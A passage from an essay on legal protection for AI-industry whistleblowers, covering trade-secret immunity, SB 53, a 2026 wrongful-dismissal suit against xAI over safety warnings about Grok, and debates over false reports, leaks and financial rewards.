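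The trade-secret immunity again depends on a suspected breach of the law. If the researcher believes only that the model is dangerous, SB 53 may protect her report to the attorney general, but the immunity may not cover the test log she attaches. The immunity also applies only to disclosures to federal, state and local officials in the United States, so it would not cover sending the log to the AI Office in Brussels, a journalist or an independent evaluator such as METR.

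The Act also does not permit anyone to break into files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a manager at an insurance company had taken boxes of documents and a laptop, and said he meant to use the material to report wrongdoing. A federal judge refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he had taken them solely for that purpose. An employee with a good defence may therefore still face months of litigation.

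Courts in employment cases weigh the circumstances. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeal court considered how the employee obtained the documents, whom she showed them to and why, what they contained, the company's confidentiality policy, and whether she could have preserved the evidence in another way. Under that approach, the researcher would be in a fairly strong position if she gave her lawyer her own email about the 5 per cent failure rate, but in a weak one if she downloaded the whole team's files or searched a folder that her job gave her no reason to open.

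A whistleblower is often safest taking no documents. She can tell an official that a test log exists, when she created it and who approved the release, and let the official demand the documents from the company. This also avoids most disputes over privilege, which belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it by giving the official an email sent to the company's lawyers. But this approach works only if the company still has the log when the demand arrives.

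### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, for wrongful dismissal and retaliation. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives his account.

Kim says he warned colleagues in January 2025 that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stricter biological tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told staff that "AI safety is useless" and told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and in August he sent a written report to the legal department, and a copy reached Ba. On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk. The following Monday, days before a planned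 presentation to xAI's leaders, Ba dismissed Kim and said the safety project was "not working out".

The companies have said very little in public. Neither immediately responded to requests for comment when Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim repeated his allegations at a New York City Council hearing in October. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that a SpaceX government relations manager, asked there about the dismissal, replied, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath. But the manager may well not have known why xAI dismissed one engineer five months before SpaceX bought the company, and her answer neither confirms nor denies Kim's allegations.

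Kim lost his job two weeks before California enacted SB 53, so his main claim rests on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. His lawyers must therefore connect each danger to a law. For biological weapons and bombs, they cite a federal statute against distributing information on how to make them. It applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends a violent crime, and a company rarely knows that about a stranger using its chatbot. They also cite a California provision that calls for guardrails against bioterrorism and bias, but it reads more like a statement of policy than a rule for companies. These weaknesses may not defeat Kim's claim, because he needs only reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking the law. But they show how much effort it takes to find a statute that fits a complaint about a dangerous model.

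SB 53 would have helped with part of Kim's case. He would probably have been a covered employee from July 2025, when he moved full-time to the safety team. The law's catastrophic risks include help with biological weapons but not racial bias, and Kim's written report and last weeks of work concerned bias. xAI could have argued that it dismissed him over a project that SB 53 does not protect.

Timing is the strongest part of Kim's case on motive, since Ba acted one working day after Kim had briefed Musk. Kim also says that Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected to the dismissal and later told him that Ba kept changing the reason for it. But Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. If that was the main reason, his grievance would be about money, though stopping the vesting could also have been part of the retaliation. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety,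 a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, so he has both a professional and a financial interest in the outcome.

The suit also depends on records that Kim may not have. He says that an HR employee took his laptop the same evening and that xAI cut off his access to its systems. In the complaint, he mentions a written report on bias but doesn't say whether he put his warnings about weapons in writing. If he gave them only in conversation, he will need colleagues such as Hendrycks to confirm them. xAI might claim privilege over the bias report because he sent it to the legal department, but he also gave the findings to engineers, and the facts in it are not privileged.

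A whistleblower can tell a regulator when a company's records are misleading. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. If this is true, the company's papers might have contained a false description that looked normal to a regulator. An employee could have told the AI Office, but its whistleblower tool did not open until three months later.

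### False alarms, leaks and rewards

Companies have reason to worry that protection will encourage mistaken reports. The researcher might report ten seemingly dangerous answers to the attorney general that turn out to be in any textbook. Requiring reasonable belief discourages careless reports but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Suppose officials receive 40 reports a year, each takes a week to check, and four describe real dangers. They would spend 36 weeks on false alarms, which is a lot for a small office but worthwhile if even one of the four dangers could have led to a mass outbreak. A mistaken report also does the company much less harm if it goes to an official, who can check it in confidence, than if it appears in a newspaper.

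An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also abuse the system by filing a report to make dismissal harder. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help people with a real grievance, since motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the presumption would also protect someone who filed a report after the company had already decided to dismiss them, so it would be fairer to let employers rebut it with records dated before the report.

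The risk of leaks is a more serious objection when the subject is biology, because a whistleblower who publishes the ten answers to prove her point might cause the harm she fears. Secure official channels reduce this risk, so Bullock and Arnold recommend a government hotline with set procedures for handling sensitive reports. They argue that companies would also benefit, because trade secrets would be less likely to reach competitors. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep reports confidential or accept them anonymously, which gives a frightened employee more reason to go to a journalist.

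Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers whistleblowers financial rewards, which might persuade more people to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. It made awards to 47 people in the 2024 financial year. GAO reports that the SEC and the tax authorities receive many claims that do not meet their criteria, and that sorting through these can delay payment of valid claims. A similar programme for AI would probably attract weak claims too, since employees may not know whether a test result amounts to a violation.

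Current fines are also too small to fund a persuasive reward. A reward of 30 per cent of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty would be $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up about $1.7 million in OpenAI equity to keep his freedom to criticise the company. Lawmakers could do more for someone in his position by expressly forbidding companies to cancel equity in retaliation. This would cost the state nothing and would not reward weak claims.
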